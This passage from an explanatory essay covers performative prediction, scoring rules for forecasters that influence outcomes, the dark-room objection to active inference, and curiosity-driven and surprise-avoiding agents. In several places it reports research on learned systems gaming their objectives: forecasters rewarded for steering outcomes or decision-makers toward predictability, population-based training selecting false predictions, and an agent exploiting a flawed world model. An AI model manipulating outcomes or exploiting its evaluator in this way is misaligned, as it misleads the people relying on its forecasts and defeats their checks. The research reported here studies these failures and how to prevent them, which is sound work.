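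Another solution is to forecast what would follow from each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works, no single forecast can be right. But policymakers can be given two forecasts that are both right, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing.

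But policymakers who believe both forecasts will always impose distancing, so they will never see what happens without it. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasts that are correct for the responses people choose from forecasts that are also correct for the responses they do not choose.

### Scoring rules for forecasters with influence

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if any other report scores worse. Squared error is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score used to train language models. Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasters who do affect the outcome. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is a situation where exactly one report is accurate but a different report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report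 is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

For yes-or-no questions, some proper scoring rules bring the best report as close to the truth as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize a mistake at some probabilities exponentially more than the same mistake at others. A model trained with such a rule might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth.

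Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 situations with five possible outcomes, scoring reports by squared error. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy models with simple linear responses, so the figure is only a rough guide to the inaccuracy of such reports elsewhere. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

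One of Boeken and colleagues' solutions is to score the forecast's error without rewarding predictable outcomes. In the loan example, the score is (q − p)², which is zero at the accurate forecast of 25 percent and positive everywhere else. The bank cannot observe q, but it can estimate (q − p)² from two borrowers who received the same forecast and whose outcomes are independent. If y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) equals (q − p)² on average. This method doesn't work for a one-off event such as a bank run, because there is no second outcome. Even if f(p) were known perfectly, the newspaper's forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all receive the same score.

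*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a decision-maker who asks for forecasts of what would happen under each option and then picks one. A lone forecaster can improve its score by steering the decision-maker towards an option with predictable results. Hudson instead has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. An outcome that is easy to predict then gives no forecaster an advantage, so the incentive to steer disappears. In a toy environment, training on this objective improved both the forecasts and the decisions, and it could undo manipulation that forecasters had already learned.

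### When training rewards influence

A false forecast with a good score is a problem only if the training process can find it. Ordinary supervised training treats recorded outcomes as fixed. In the loan example, the gradient of the expected squared error with q held fixed is

2(p − q) = 0.8p − 0.2,

which is zero at p = 0.25. If the calculation also includes the effect of p on q, the gradient is 0.4 − 0.4p. This is positive for every forecast below 1, so following it downhill leads to a forecast of 0. Ordinary training uses the first gradient and reaches the accurate forecast, because no step of the calculation includes how borrowers would have behaved under a different forecast.

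Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent lead to accurate forecasts for this reason. Prediction markets produce nearly accurate forecasts if each trader has little weight. When several forecasts would be accurate, as in the bank-run example, the starting point determines which one results.

Other training methods can reward influence even when the loss function stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but it makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

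The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the false prediction. Gradient descent did not reward it, but models that happened to make it faced an easier task afterwards, so the selection step copied them.

Developers could make the same mistake by hand. Suppose a bank tries a forecast of 0 in one city and 25 percent in another, and borrowers respond as in the loan example. If the bank keeps whichever forecast has the lower squared error, it will keep the false forecast of 0.

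The problem can arise without any selection between models. In a second test, Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximise only their immediate reward in a game where cooperating lost them half a point at once and gained them a full point in the next round. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, should therefore have stopped cooperating, but in three of five runs they kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that cooperated in one round had usually cooperated in the round before, so the method credited the current action with a reward that came from the previous one.

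Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented such behaviour in both tests by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited a different learner. This did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Sequence models learn to continue a record of actions and observations, and they can misread their own actions in another way. The model in Ortega and colleagues' game with two boxes takes its own random pick as proof of where the prize is, so it is certain of winning. Treating the pick a as an intervention, which carries no information about the prize's location θ, corrects the prediction to

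P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2.

Opening the box reveals the truth in that game, but in a longer game the delusion can survive repeated evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues describe a bandit with five arms, where the best arm pays 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best arm 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent of the time. A model that imitates this expert and has just picked arm 3 will treat its own pick as six times more likely if arm 3 is the best than if another arm is. If arm 3 then fails to pay, that failure is only a third as likely if arm 3 is the best. Together, the pick and the failure double the model's odds that arm 3 is the best.

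In one sample run, the model chose arm 3, an inferior arm, in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Treating its picks as interventions removes the factor of six, so each failure cuts the odds on that arm to a third. With this correction, the model was choosing the best arm most of the time by the end of all three sample runs.

The deluded model's belief is not self-confirming, because the model keeps receiving observations that count against the belief. But the model also wrongly treats its own picks as evidence, which outweighs those observations, and it becomes more confident in the wrong arm the longer it plays.

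Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its actions correctly if, at each step of the model's own play, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the expert would have done. Recorded demonstrations are generally not enough, because they do not show how the same expert would have continued after the model's choice. The problem is small when the observations reveal the hidden facts.

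In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that a model can also recover by training on its own attempts, as long as it learns how they turned out. They used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct positions in every game, while the correct positions of the other five changed. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so the model learned to expect success after the last switches moved, even when it was only guessing.

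The researchers then trained the model on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The extra training corrected the model's overconfidence but barely changed its accuracy at finding the code, which went from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. By contrast, Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text enters a web corpus and developers retrain on it, the new training will only confirm the model's delusions. That text lacks the labelled results that corrected the padlock model.

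Douglas and colleagues also describe a model that is wrong about its own future actions. In a game of three moves, playing three diamonds always wins, opening with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Players who move at random win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond. A model that imitates the winners therefore opens with a diamond in a third of its games, as if a random player were going to make its later moves. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, that share rises to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths, and approaches 1.

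A language model could treat its own words as interventions only if it could tell them apart from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found signs that models can make this distinction after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading the other models' answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no difference before post-training.

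However, lower entropy means that a model is more confident about what comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey show that these models respond differently to their own text, but a model could also become more confident after reading its own text because it wrongly took that text as evidence.

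## The dark-room objection and the replies from active inference

A bank scored on squared error can improve its score by making its borrowers easier to predict. An agent that controls everything it observes could go much further by moving to a place where nothing happens. Critics have long raised this objection to theories that explain behaviour as an effort to avoid surprise.

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends the idea to all living things. Active inference, which grew out of that principle, treats perception, learning and action as ways to keep an agent's observations in line with its model. An agent that expects to be warm but feels cold can revise its expectation or move into the sun.

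### The argument

The objection has four steps:

1. The agent always acts to minimise its surprisal.
2. A dark, silent room where nothing changes offers the least surprisal.
3. The agent should therefore enter such a room and stay there.
4. Animals do not do this.

If the fourth step is true, at least one of the first two must be false of animals. A theorist could reject the first step and accept that animals also seek rewards, through habits they learn by trial and error. But as Sims (2017) explains in *The Problems with Prediction*, the theory would then lose much of its appeal, which is that a single principle accounts for both perception and action. Most defenders reject the second step instead.

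The problem was already familiar when Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debated it in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, an article written as a conversation. That year, Gershman and Daw raised a related difficulty, which Sims discusses. They asked whether a wolf that finds a glut of deer should eat only its usual amount, and whether a woman who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. A defender can answer that the woman also has a deeper expectation of being fed, which outweighs her expectation of being poor.

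The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the debate in 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*. They begin with the obvious answer that hunger would drive the agent out, then give the philosopher Colin Klein's reply that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." The theory therefore still has to explain why minimising prediction error would make the agent leave.

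Another obvious answer is that exploring now makes the world more predictable later. Sun and Firestone accept that this may explain some behaviour but doubt that it explains why people dance, give to charity or ride rollercoasters.

### Why a dark room might be surprising

In the 2012 conversation, Friston answers that the objection confuses two quantities. The first, H(s), is how much the sensations vary, and it is close to zero in a dark room because they hardly vary there. The second, H(s | m), is the average surprisal of those sensations under the agent's model m. Friston's principle concerns the second, which can be high even when the sensations don't change.

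Suppose a cave fish's model gives darkness a probability of 99 percent, while a sparrow's model gives it 1 percent during the day. Each glance at a dark cave then carries about 0.01 bits of surprisal for the fish and 6.6 bits for the sparrow. To minimize surprisal, the fish should stay and the sparrow should leave. Friston notes that some animals have evolved to live in caves.

However, a sparrow that learns from experience will get used to the dark. If its initial 1 percent expectation of darkness has the weight of 100 earlier glances, then after 900 glances at darkness it will expect darkness about 90 percent of the time, and the next dark glance will carry only 0.15 bits of surprise. The reply therefore needs an expectation that evidence cannot easily change. Friston includes an animal's body and brain structure in its "model", so evolution can supply expectations that will persist through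 a few hours in a cave.

Thornton objected that a theorist who can choose the model freely can explain any behaviour. He imagined robots with cameras at a football match. All are built to minimise surprisal, and all see a pink blob. One robot does nothing because blobs are normal under its model. Another wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag to look at, because patches of plain colour are improbable under its model. A third understands football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

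Friston replied that only one model would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark was not convinced, because many species share the same woodland and all survive for a time. Friston also accepted that part of his account is a deliberate tautology, like the statement that the fittest organisms are those that survive.

Sun and Firestone compare this reply to B. F. Skinner's defence of his view that reinforcement explains all behaviour. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music alone without any reward. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, and Chomsky objected that such an explanation would fit anything a person did. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma in the claim that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms. The claim may well be false if it refers to a real prediction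 in people's heads, and it explains nothing if it only redescribes the fact that people leave.

This criticism is strong when the theorist infers an agent's expectations from its behaviour, but weaker when a designer specifies them in advance, because anyone can then calculate, before observing the agent, whether it should leave the room.

### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that agents predict good outcomes and act to make them happen. An animal keeps predicting healthy blood sugar throughout a famine, and the gap between this prediction and its actual blood sugar drives it to look for food. On this account, a desire is a kind of prediction. A thirsty person predicts that they are drinking, and drinking removes the error.

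But the person could also remove the error by predicting that they will stay thirsty. Sun and Firestone, drawing on Klein, ask why an agent would look for water when it could change its prediction instead. One possible answer is that some predictions cannot change. Klein doubts this, because people go without water when they are fasting, on hunger strike or afraid that the supply is unsafe. A theorist could add these exceptions to the prediction, but it would then describe what people do rather than explain it.

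Van de Cruys and colleagues' answer relies on precision, which is roughly the confidence an agent has in a prediction or a sensation. In a simple case with bell-shaped uncertainty, an agent that predicts a value m and senses a value s arrives at the belief

(w_m × m + w_s × s) / (w_m + w_s),

where w_m and w_s are the precisions of the prediction and the sensation. Suppose a lizard predicts a body temperature of 35°C but senses 25°C. If the two precisions are equal, it will believe that its temperature is 30°C. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the sensation, it will believe 34°C. That leaves a gap of 9 degrees between its belief and what it senses, which it can close by moving to a warm rock.

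If the lizard used each new belief as its next prediction, ten cold readings would lower that prediction to 28.5°C, and the lizard would lose most of its reason to move. To keep looking for warmth, it has to keep predicting 35°C despite the evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept something close to this and describe the agent's confidence in good outcomes as "initially unwarranted". They add that this confidence can change. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths and then does badly will lower her expectations, and a hunger striker temporarily gives more precision to a political commitment than to signals from the stomach.

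Optimism of this kind can produce its own evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo treatments, where people who confidently expect pain relief get some, and the effect changes when experimenters alter that confidence. They also cite William James's point that people sometimes have to adopt a belief before they can find out whether it is true. The bandit agent's optimistic prior helps it in the same way.

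Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), reply with a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the body at the right temperature. This room fulfils every prediction about bodily needs, but most people would still want to leave. A defender of the theory could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes. But what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, since an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation and dread a feast. Sun and Firestone conclude that this defence reintroduces the desires that the theory was supposed to replace with predictions.

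They also point out that people make predictions they hope will turn out false. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people acted to fulfil their predictions, this person would drink more, and the friends, having heard the prediction, would encourage it. The precision account could explain this by giving the prediction low precision. But the person may be quite sure of it, so the theory must distinguish confidence that an event will happen from whatever makes a person try to bring it about.

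The AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives another reason to separate changing one's mind from changing the world, in an essay quoted at length in the forum post *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. After a failed prediction, the observation shows what the agent should have predicted, but after a failed action, no observation shows which other action would have worked. Byrnes concludes that the two require different learning algorithms. The post replies that a brain or machine could run two algorithms and still need a theory of how they work together. That seems right, but it leaves open how the combined system decides whether to change its mind or the world in a particular case.

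The decision may also have to be quick. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, considers a person who opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the brain signals upwards only that its prediction was wrong, it will need many guesses to work out what is there. If it passes on the full difference between the prediction and the elephant, the signal is as large as a description of the elephant. Klein accepts that error signals work well in some parts of the brain, such as those that control movement, but he doubts that they can explain motivation.

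### Expected free energy

Another reply comes from the mathematics of planning. An agent usually cannot calculate its surprisal exactly, because it would have to add up every possible hidden cause of what it observed. It can instead work with an upper limit called free energy. If Q(x) is its belief about a hidden state x, and o is its observation, the free energy is

F = E_Q[log Q(x) − log p(o, x)] = −log p(o) + D_KL[Q(x) ‖ p(x | o)].

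Here E_Q is an average over the agent's belief, and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. D_KL is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

In the train example, the assistant gives the first timeout a probability of 0.55, which means a surprisal of 0.86 bits. After the timeout, the assistant should raise its probability of "dead" from 10 to 18 percent. If it stays at 10 percent, its free energy is 0.90 bits. Updating to 18 percent removes the extra 0.04 bits, but perception cannot reduce free energy any further. To avoid the remaining 0.86 bits in future, the assistant has to change what it observes, for instance by sending no more requests.

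When an active inference agent plans, it minimises a different quantity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent concerned with the long run should minimise its expected free energy, which gives it a reason to leave the room. In the form set out by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, the expected free energy of a plan π is approximately

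G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[D_KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))].

Both averages are over the observations that the agent expects if it follows the plan. The first, instrumental term uses a probability distribution p̃ to represent the agent's preferences. This distribution gives high probability to observations the agent wants, so the term is low when the agent expects to get them. The second, epistemic term measures how much the agent expects its observations to change its belief about x. Because of the minus sign, expecting more information from a plan lowers its expected free energy.

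Suppose an animal in a dark room believes there is a 50 percent chance of food outside. Its preference distribution gives 1/2 to seeing food, 1/4 to seeing darkness, 1/16 to seeing bare ground, and the rest to other sights. If it stays, it sees darkness and learns nothing, so G is 2 bits. If it goes out, it will see either food or bare ground, so the instrumental term is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5 bits. Going out also tells it whether there is food, a gain of 1 bit of information. Subtracting this epistemic term brings G down to 1.5 bits, so the animal leaves, though it would have stayed without that term.

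But the agent works out how much it will learn from its own current beliefs. If the animal is 99 percent sure that there is no food outside, it expects to gain only 0.08 bits by looking, and G for leaving rises to 3.9 bits. It stays, even if there is in fact plenty of food. With these preferences, the epistemic term lowers the probability of food at which the animal will go out from 67 percent to 35 percent. An animal that is more pessimistic than that will not check unless it also counts the value of later meals. (In simulations of bacteria, agents that pursue only their goals can likewise get stuck with poor models.)

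Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify how far ahead an agent plans, whether a day or a lifetime, so the theory can fit almost any behaviour. They also argue that better predictions later offer little to people who replay a favourite song they know by heart, or to a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach may not explain rollercoasters or poetry in detail. They hold that the free energy principle is a framework for producing testable models and cannot itself be tested.

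Another forum post, *The way you go depends a good deal on where you want to get*, argues that agents minimise only present free energy, not future free energy, and that the only sensation an action can change immediately is the agent's sense of its own action. Walking towards a dark room does not make anything darker yet, so the agent gains nothing by it. This blocks the dark-room argument, but the agent's choice then depends on which actions it expects of itself, and the theorist still has to explain where those expectations come from.

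### Does curiosity follow from the theory?

Seth and colleagues write that the epistemic terms arise "naturally" from the mathematics and were not added separately. Yet three of these four researchers also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which reaches a different conclusion about the standard formula.

Millidge and colleagues start from ordinary free energy, which has a cost for changing one's mind. Once an observation has arrived, this cost is sensible because it stops the agent from reading too much into noise. They then extend the same quantity to observations that the agent has yet to make, and call the result the free energy of the future. The cost carries over, so an agent that minimises this quantity pursues its goals while learning as little as it can. They prove that

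expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain.

For the animal in the example, the free energy of the future is 2 bits if it stays in the dark and 2.5 if it leaves, so it stays. Subtracting the expected information makes the animal curious, but Millidge and colleagues point out that nothing in the original principle requires the subtraction. They also show that the free energy of the future is an upper limit on the agent's expected surprisal relative to its preferences, so lowering it pushes that surprisal down. Expected free energy is usually a lower limit, so an agent can reduce it while its expected surprisal rises. The animal does this by going outside, which raises its expected surprisal from 2 bits to 2.5.

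Millidge and colleagues propose another quantity, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. It has the same epistemic term, so it still gives the agent a reason to explore, and its justification is clearer. In the animal's case, it has the same values as expected free energy. Adopting this quantity can explain why the agent leaves the room, but it also changes the first step of the dark-room argument, because the agent no longer simply minimises surprisal.

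The dispute has continued in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2026), where Champion, Bowman and colleagues try to derive four existing formulas for expected free energy from a single definition. One definition yields all four, but nobody has justified it rigorously. Another has a justification but yields only two, and the formula with the epistemic term, which rewards information, is not one of them.

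Even the definition that yields all four formulas limits what an agent can consistently prefer. Suppose an agent sees food 60 percent of the time when food is present and 40 percent of the time when it is absent. If the agent wants to see food 80 percent of the time, Champion and colleagues calculate that food must be present with a probability of 200 percent, because even if food were always present, the agent would see it only 60 percent of the time. They also discuss work from 2023 in which Friston and others derived a link between the two kinds of free energy, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuation. In those systems, observations reveal the state of the world almost perfectly, which is usually not true for an agent that needs to explore.

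*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends Friston's approach but suggests treating active inference as inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it. In practice, researchers add further rewards for information when a task needs them. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes an agent that must work out the hidden rule of a game with three coloured balls. The agent's preferences make "correct" feedback about 3,000 times as probable as "incorrect". The researchers supplement expected free energy with the information the agent expects to gain about which model of the game is right, so it looks for evidence about the rule as well as the balls.

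That addition should help an agent that is unsure which of several models is true, but it helps less if the agent has already dismissed the true model, because the agent then expects to learn little from testing it. An agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior might also avoid the test despite a reward for information, if it expected the consequences to be bad enough.

### Ignorance and false belief

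The agent in the dark room need not believe anything false. It might stay because it likes the dark, while giving a 50 percent probability to there being food outside. It is then ignorant of what is outside, and may know that it is. Its surprisal is low because it correctly predicts darkness. The original objection is therefore about what the agent will bother to find out, and it involves none of the three routes described earlier: self-confirming beliefs, self-fulfilling predictions and self-generated evidence.

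The dark room becomes a case of self-confirming belief if the agent enters it with a false belief. If an animal is 99 percent sure there is no food outside when there is some, staying inside keeps it from making the only observation that would correct it. But the darkness did not cause this belief, and a bright, busy room with no view of the food would preserve it equally well.

Friston's first reply instead involves a self-fulfilling prediction. A sparrow that expects not to stay in dark places leaves them, which makes the expectation true. Optimistic predictions that succeed are also self-fulfilling, as when the lizard reaches the rock and warms up to 35°C.

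An optimistic prediction that fails is harder to classify. If there is no warm rock, the lizard keeps believing its temperature is 34°C while its body stays at 25°C. This belief is false but not self-confirming, because every reading contradicts it and the lizard gives the readings little weight. The lizard is closer to Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist, who keeps seeing disappointing sales but whose assumptions exclude the truth. But the lizard receives the evidence it needs, and it will correct the belief if repeated failure lowers the precision of its prediction.

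Whether the lizard has a false belief depends on how it uses the 35°C figure. A thermostat set to 20°C in a cold room does not believe that the room is at 20°C. Likewise, 35°C could be a target that the lizard uses only to decide when to move. But if the lizard also uses its optimistic estimate to judge how long it can survive in the cold, it is treating the estimate as a forecast, and the error could kill it.

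Champion and colleagues keep these uses apart by giving the agent one distribution for what it expects and another for what it wants. They note that some earlier work conflated the two, including a paper that compared the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what they already believe. Millidge and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent keep an unbiased model for prediction and a biased copy for choosing actions. Control as inference, a related approach discussed in *The way you go depends a good deal on where you want to get*, also keeps goals out of perception, but it explores at random rather than seeking useful information.

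Mixing the two distributions can produce self-generated evidence. Active inference agents often plan by assuming that they will reach their goals and working out which actions would most probably have led there. This is a harmless way to choose actions, but if the agent then treats the assumed success as information about how likely success is, it counts its own preference as evidence. Ortega and colleagues' model made a similar error when it counted its own random pick as evidence about the prize.

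In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated agent to study the paradox. They trace it to the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world, which they argue is a legacy of older theories of cognition. If a model's purpose is to control behaviour, then an expectation of warmth can be useful even in the cold, and the dark room is no longer an obvious ideal. Their diagnosis makes sense of the optimistic lizard, but it also removes the guarantee that a successful agent's beliefs are true. An agent can regulate its temperature well even if its model is wrong about most of its surroundings.

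The problem can also arise for agents that do not try to avoid surprise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends it to AI agents that maximise an internal reward. Its example is an agent trained to do laundry and rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes. Such an agent's "dark room" is whatever state gives it the most reward. The agent could know that other things are worth doing and still go on washing clothes, in which case better evidence about the world would not change its behaviour.

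## Simulated agents that avoid surprise or seek information

The dark-room debate is about what an agent would do if it followed a theory. Researchers can also build such agents, place them in a simulated world and compare what the agents learn with the truth about that world. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley did this with simulated bacteria in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020).

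### Bacteria that learn to steer

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by running and tumbling. In the simulation, a run moves the bacterium one unit forward and a tumble turns it to face a random direction. At each step it senses only whether it faces towards or away from a chemical source. It can reach the source by running when it faces the source and tumbling when it does not, but it has to learn this. It starts with random beliefs about what each action does in each situation.

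The bacteria learned under four strategies. Goal-directed learners favoured the action they thought more likely to leave them facing the source. Information-seeking learners favoured the action from which they expected to learn more about the effects of running and tumbling. A third group combined the two aims by minimising expected free energy, and a fourth acted at random. Tschantz and colleagues trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and learning period. They then tested each model in a bacterium that started 400 units from the source and acted for 1,000 steps. Learning stopped during the tests, and all the bacteria used the combined strategy, so any differences in performance came from the models.

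The goal-directed learners' models did little better than untrained ones, no matter how long the learning period was. Models from the other three groups improved with practice. The combined strategy's models needed the least practice and consistently brought the bacterium close to the source.

In a further experiment, every bacterium had 4,000 steps to learn. Still, 36 percent of the goal-directed learners' models failed to bring a bacterium even 50 units closer to the source, while every model from the other groups succeeded. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference. The researchers call this a "bad bootstrap", in which a poor early model leads to poor actions, which produce data that entrench the model.

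One failed model, chosen at random for examination, made its bacterium tumble constantly. The model predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to leave the bacterium facing the source, even when it already was. In fact, a run from that position almost always keeps the bacterium facing the source, while a tumble does so only about half the time.

Suppose a bacterium starts with a guess of 30 percent for running. It tumbles instead, and its estimate for tumbling settles near the true figure of 50 percent. Because that is higher than 30 percent, the bacterium never runs and never corrects its guess. The low guess is a self-confirming belief. As in the bandit problem, an overly high guess would have been corrected, because the bacterium would have tried running and observed the results.

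Tschantz and colleagues then gave the combined strategy to a bacterium whose model had failed. It tumbled for about 900 steps, learning less and less from each tumble while the information it expected from running stayed the same, until the strategy favored running. The bacterium then ran, found that it was still facing the source, and kept running. This recovery depended on the bacterium still being unsure about running, and its timing depended on the weight of goals relative to information, which the researchers set by hand.

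### A useful model and a true one

The combined strategy performed best but did not produce the most accurate models. Tschantz and colleagues compared each model with a reference model that had unlimited data on both actions in both situations. Information-seeking and random learners came closest to the reference, and goal-directed learners were furthest from it. The combined learners were significantly less accurate than the random ones. They had spent much of their time running towards the source, so they learned a lot about that and little else. When the researchers reversed the bacteria's preferences, the combined and goal-directed learners learned mainly about running away from the source.

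The researchers also distinguished active accuracy, how well a model predicts the results of actions the agent chooses, from passive accuracy, how well it predicts the results of random actions. Goal-directed learners had the highest active accuracy of the four groups, despite having the least accurate models overall. Information seekers had the lowest, because they kept choosing actions whose results they could not yet predict. A bacterium that always tumbles can predict the results of tumbling about as well as possible, and its mistake about running doesn't lower its active accuracy because it never runs.

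A good model therefore need not be accurate about everything. Its errors hurt performance only if they change which action looks best. For example, a bacterium trying to reach the source can do well with a vague model of what happens when it runs away, as long as the model doesn't underrate running towards the source.

Tschantz and colleagues argue that their agents succeed partly because the agents' models are inaccurate. This is partly true by definition, since active inference treats an agent's wishes as predictions. The more substantial advantage of an inaccurate model is that the agent has less to learn. They acknowledge that this could become a handicap if a new task required different behaviour.

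### Avoiding surprise in an unstable world

The goal-directed bacteria avoided surprise only in active inference's special sense. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that avoid it in the ordinary sense. At each step the agent receives the reward

r_t = log p_{t−1}(s_t),

where s_t is the state it has just reached and p_{t−1} is its estimate of how common that state is, based on what it has seen so far in the episode. The reward is the surprisal with its sign reversed, so familiar states pay best. The agent has no built-in preferences, and a state becomes attractive simply because the agent has spent time in it or in similar states.

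Berseth and colleagues trained an agent to avoid surprise in the game Tetris, and it learned to clear the blocks away. It eventually played without losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. The dark-room argument suggests that an agent that avoids surprise would do nothing, but doing nothing in Tetris lets the falling blocks pile up in ever-changing heaps. Their surprise-avoiding agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom and to stop a simulated humanoid from sliding off a cliff. Agents that sought novelty piled up strange patterns of blocks and jumped off the cliff.

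Berseth and colleagues call these environments unstable, because surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them. They measured instability by comparing the variety of states that different agents encountered. Compared with acting at random, avoiding surprise in Tetris reduced this variety by 11.9 units, while seeking novelty raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, avoiding surprise reduced it by just 2.9, while seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. They expected their method to do badly in most Atari games, where an agent can keep its surroundings predictable without much skill. Whether avoiding surprise makes an agent idle therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent.

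Even in an unstable environment, the agent may not explore enough. In one maze, enemies chase the agent, which can reach a safe room only by finding doors whose positions change between episodes. The best policy accepts more surprise at first in return for much less later, but the agent discovered it only when the researchers added a reward for visiting unfamiliar places. Without that reward, the agent didn't know about the safe room, but it had no false belief about it either, because its estimate p records which states are common and doesn't predict what lies behind a door.

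### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent can instead receive a reward for surprise, so that it seeks out whatever its model predicts badly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this form of artificial curiosity in 1991. It has a well-known flaw called the noisy-television problem. A new corridor stops being surprising once the agent has learned its layout, but every toss of a fair coin provides 1 bit of surprisal. A curious agent may therefore spend all its time tossing coins or watching static on a television.

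In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulated maze with nine rooms and a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained only on this reward never found it, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the reward with enough training.

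They did not see this problem in ordinary video games. Agents driven by curiosity, with no reward for scoring, earned more points than random play in about three-quarters of 48 Atari games. These agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to an opening they could already predict.

One way to keep a curious agent from fixating on a noisy TV is to have it ignore whatever it cannot influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails if the agent has a remote control, because it can then influence what is on the screen. Another remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, because static does not become easier to predict with practice.

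Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured how the television affects a world model. In half of their 30-by-30 grid, each cell showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, cells showed new random pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested each agent's model on the fixed half. The agent rewarded for prediction error had spent nearly all its time watching noise, and its model had an average error of 7.11, about the same as a model that gives every pixel a 50 percent chance of being white. An agent that moved at random had an error of only 2.35.

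Rewarding each reduction in error gave 2.94, worse than random wandering, because a single before-and-after comparison is a very noisy measure of learning. Bhaskara and Wang instead trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain in each cell after training, and rewarded only the error above that level. This lowered the result to 1.86. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which also rewards learning progress, describes the general problem as unsolved.

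In principle, expected free energy keeps an agent from being drawn to random noise, because it rewards observations that the agent expects to change its beliefs. An agent that knows a coin is fair expects to learn nothing from another toss. But a real agent first has to learn which parts of its world are random.

### Exploiting a learned simulator

An agent can also practise inside its own world model, which is faster and safer than practising in the real environment, but it may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a model on 10,000 games of Doom played at random, then trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside that model. In some runs the agent found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these movements don't have those effects in the real game.

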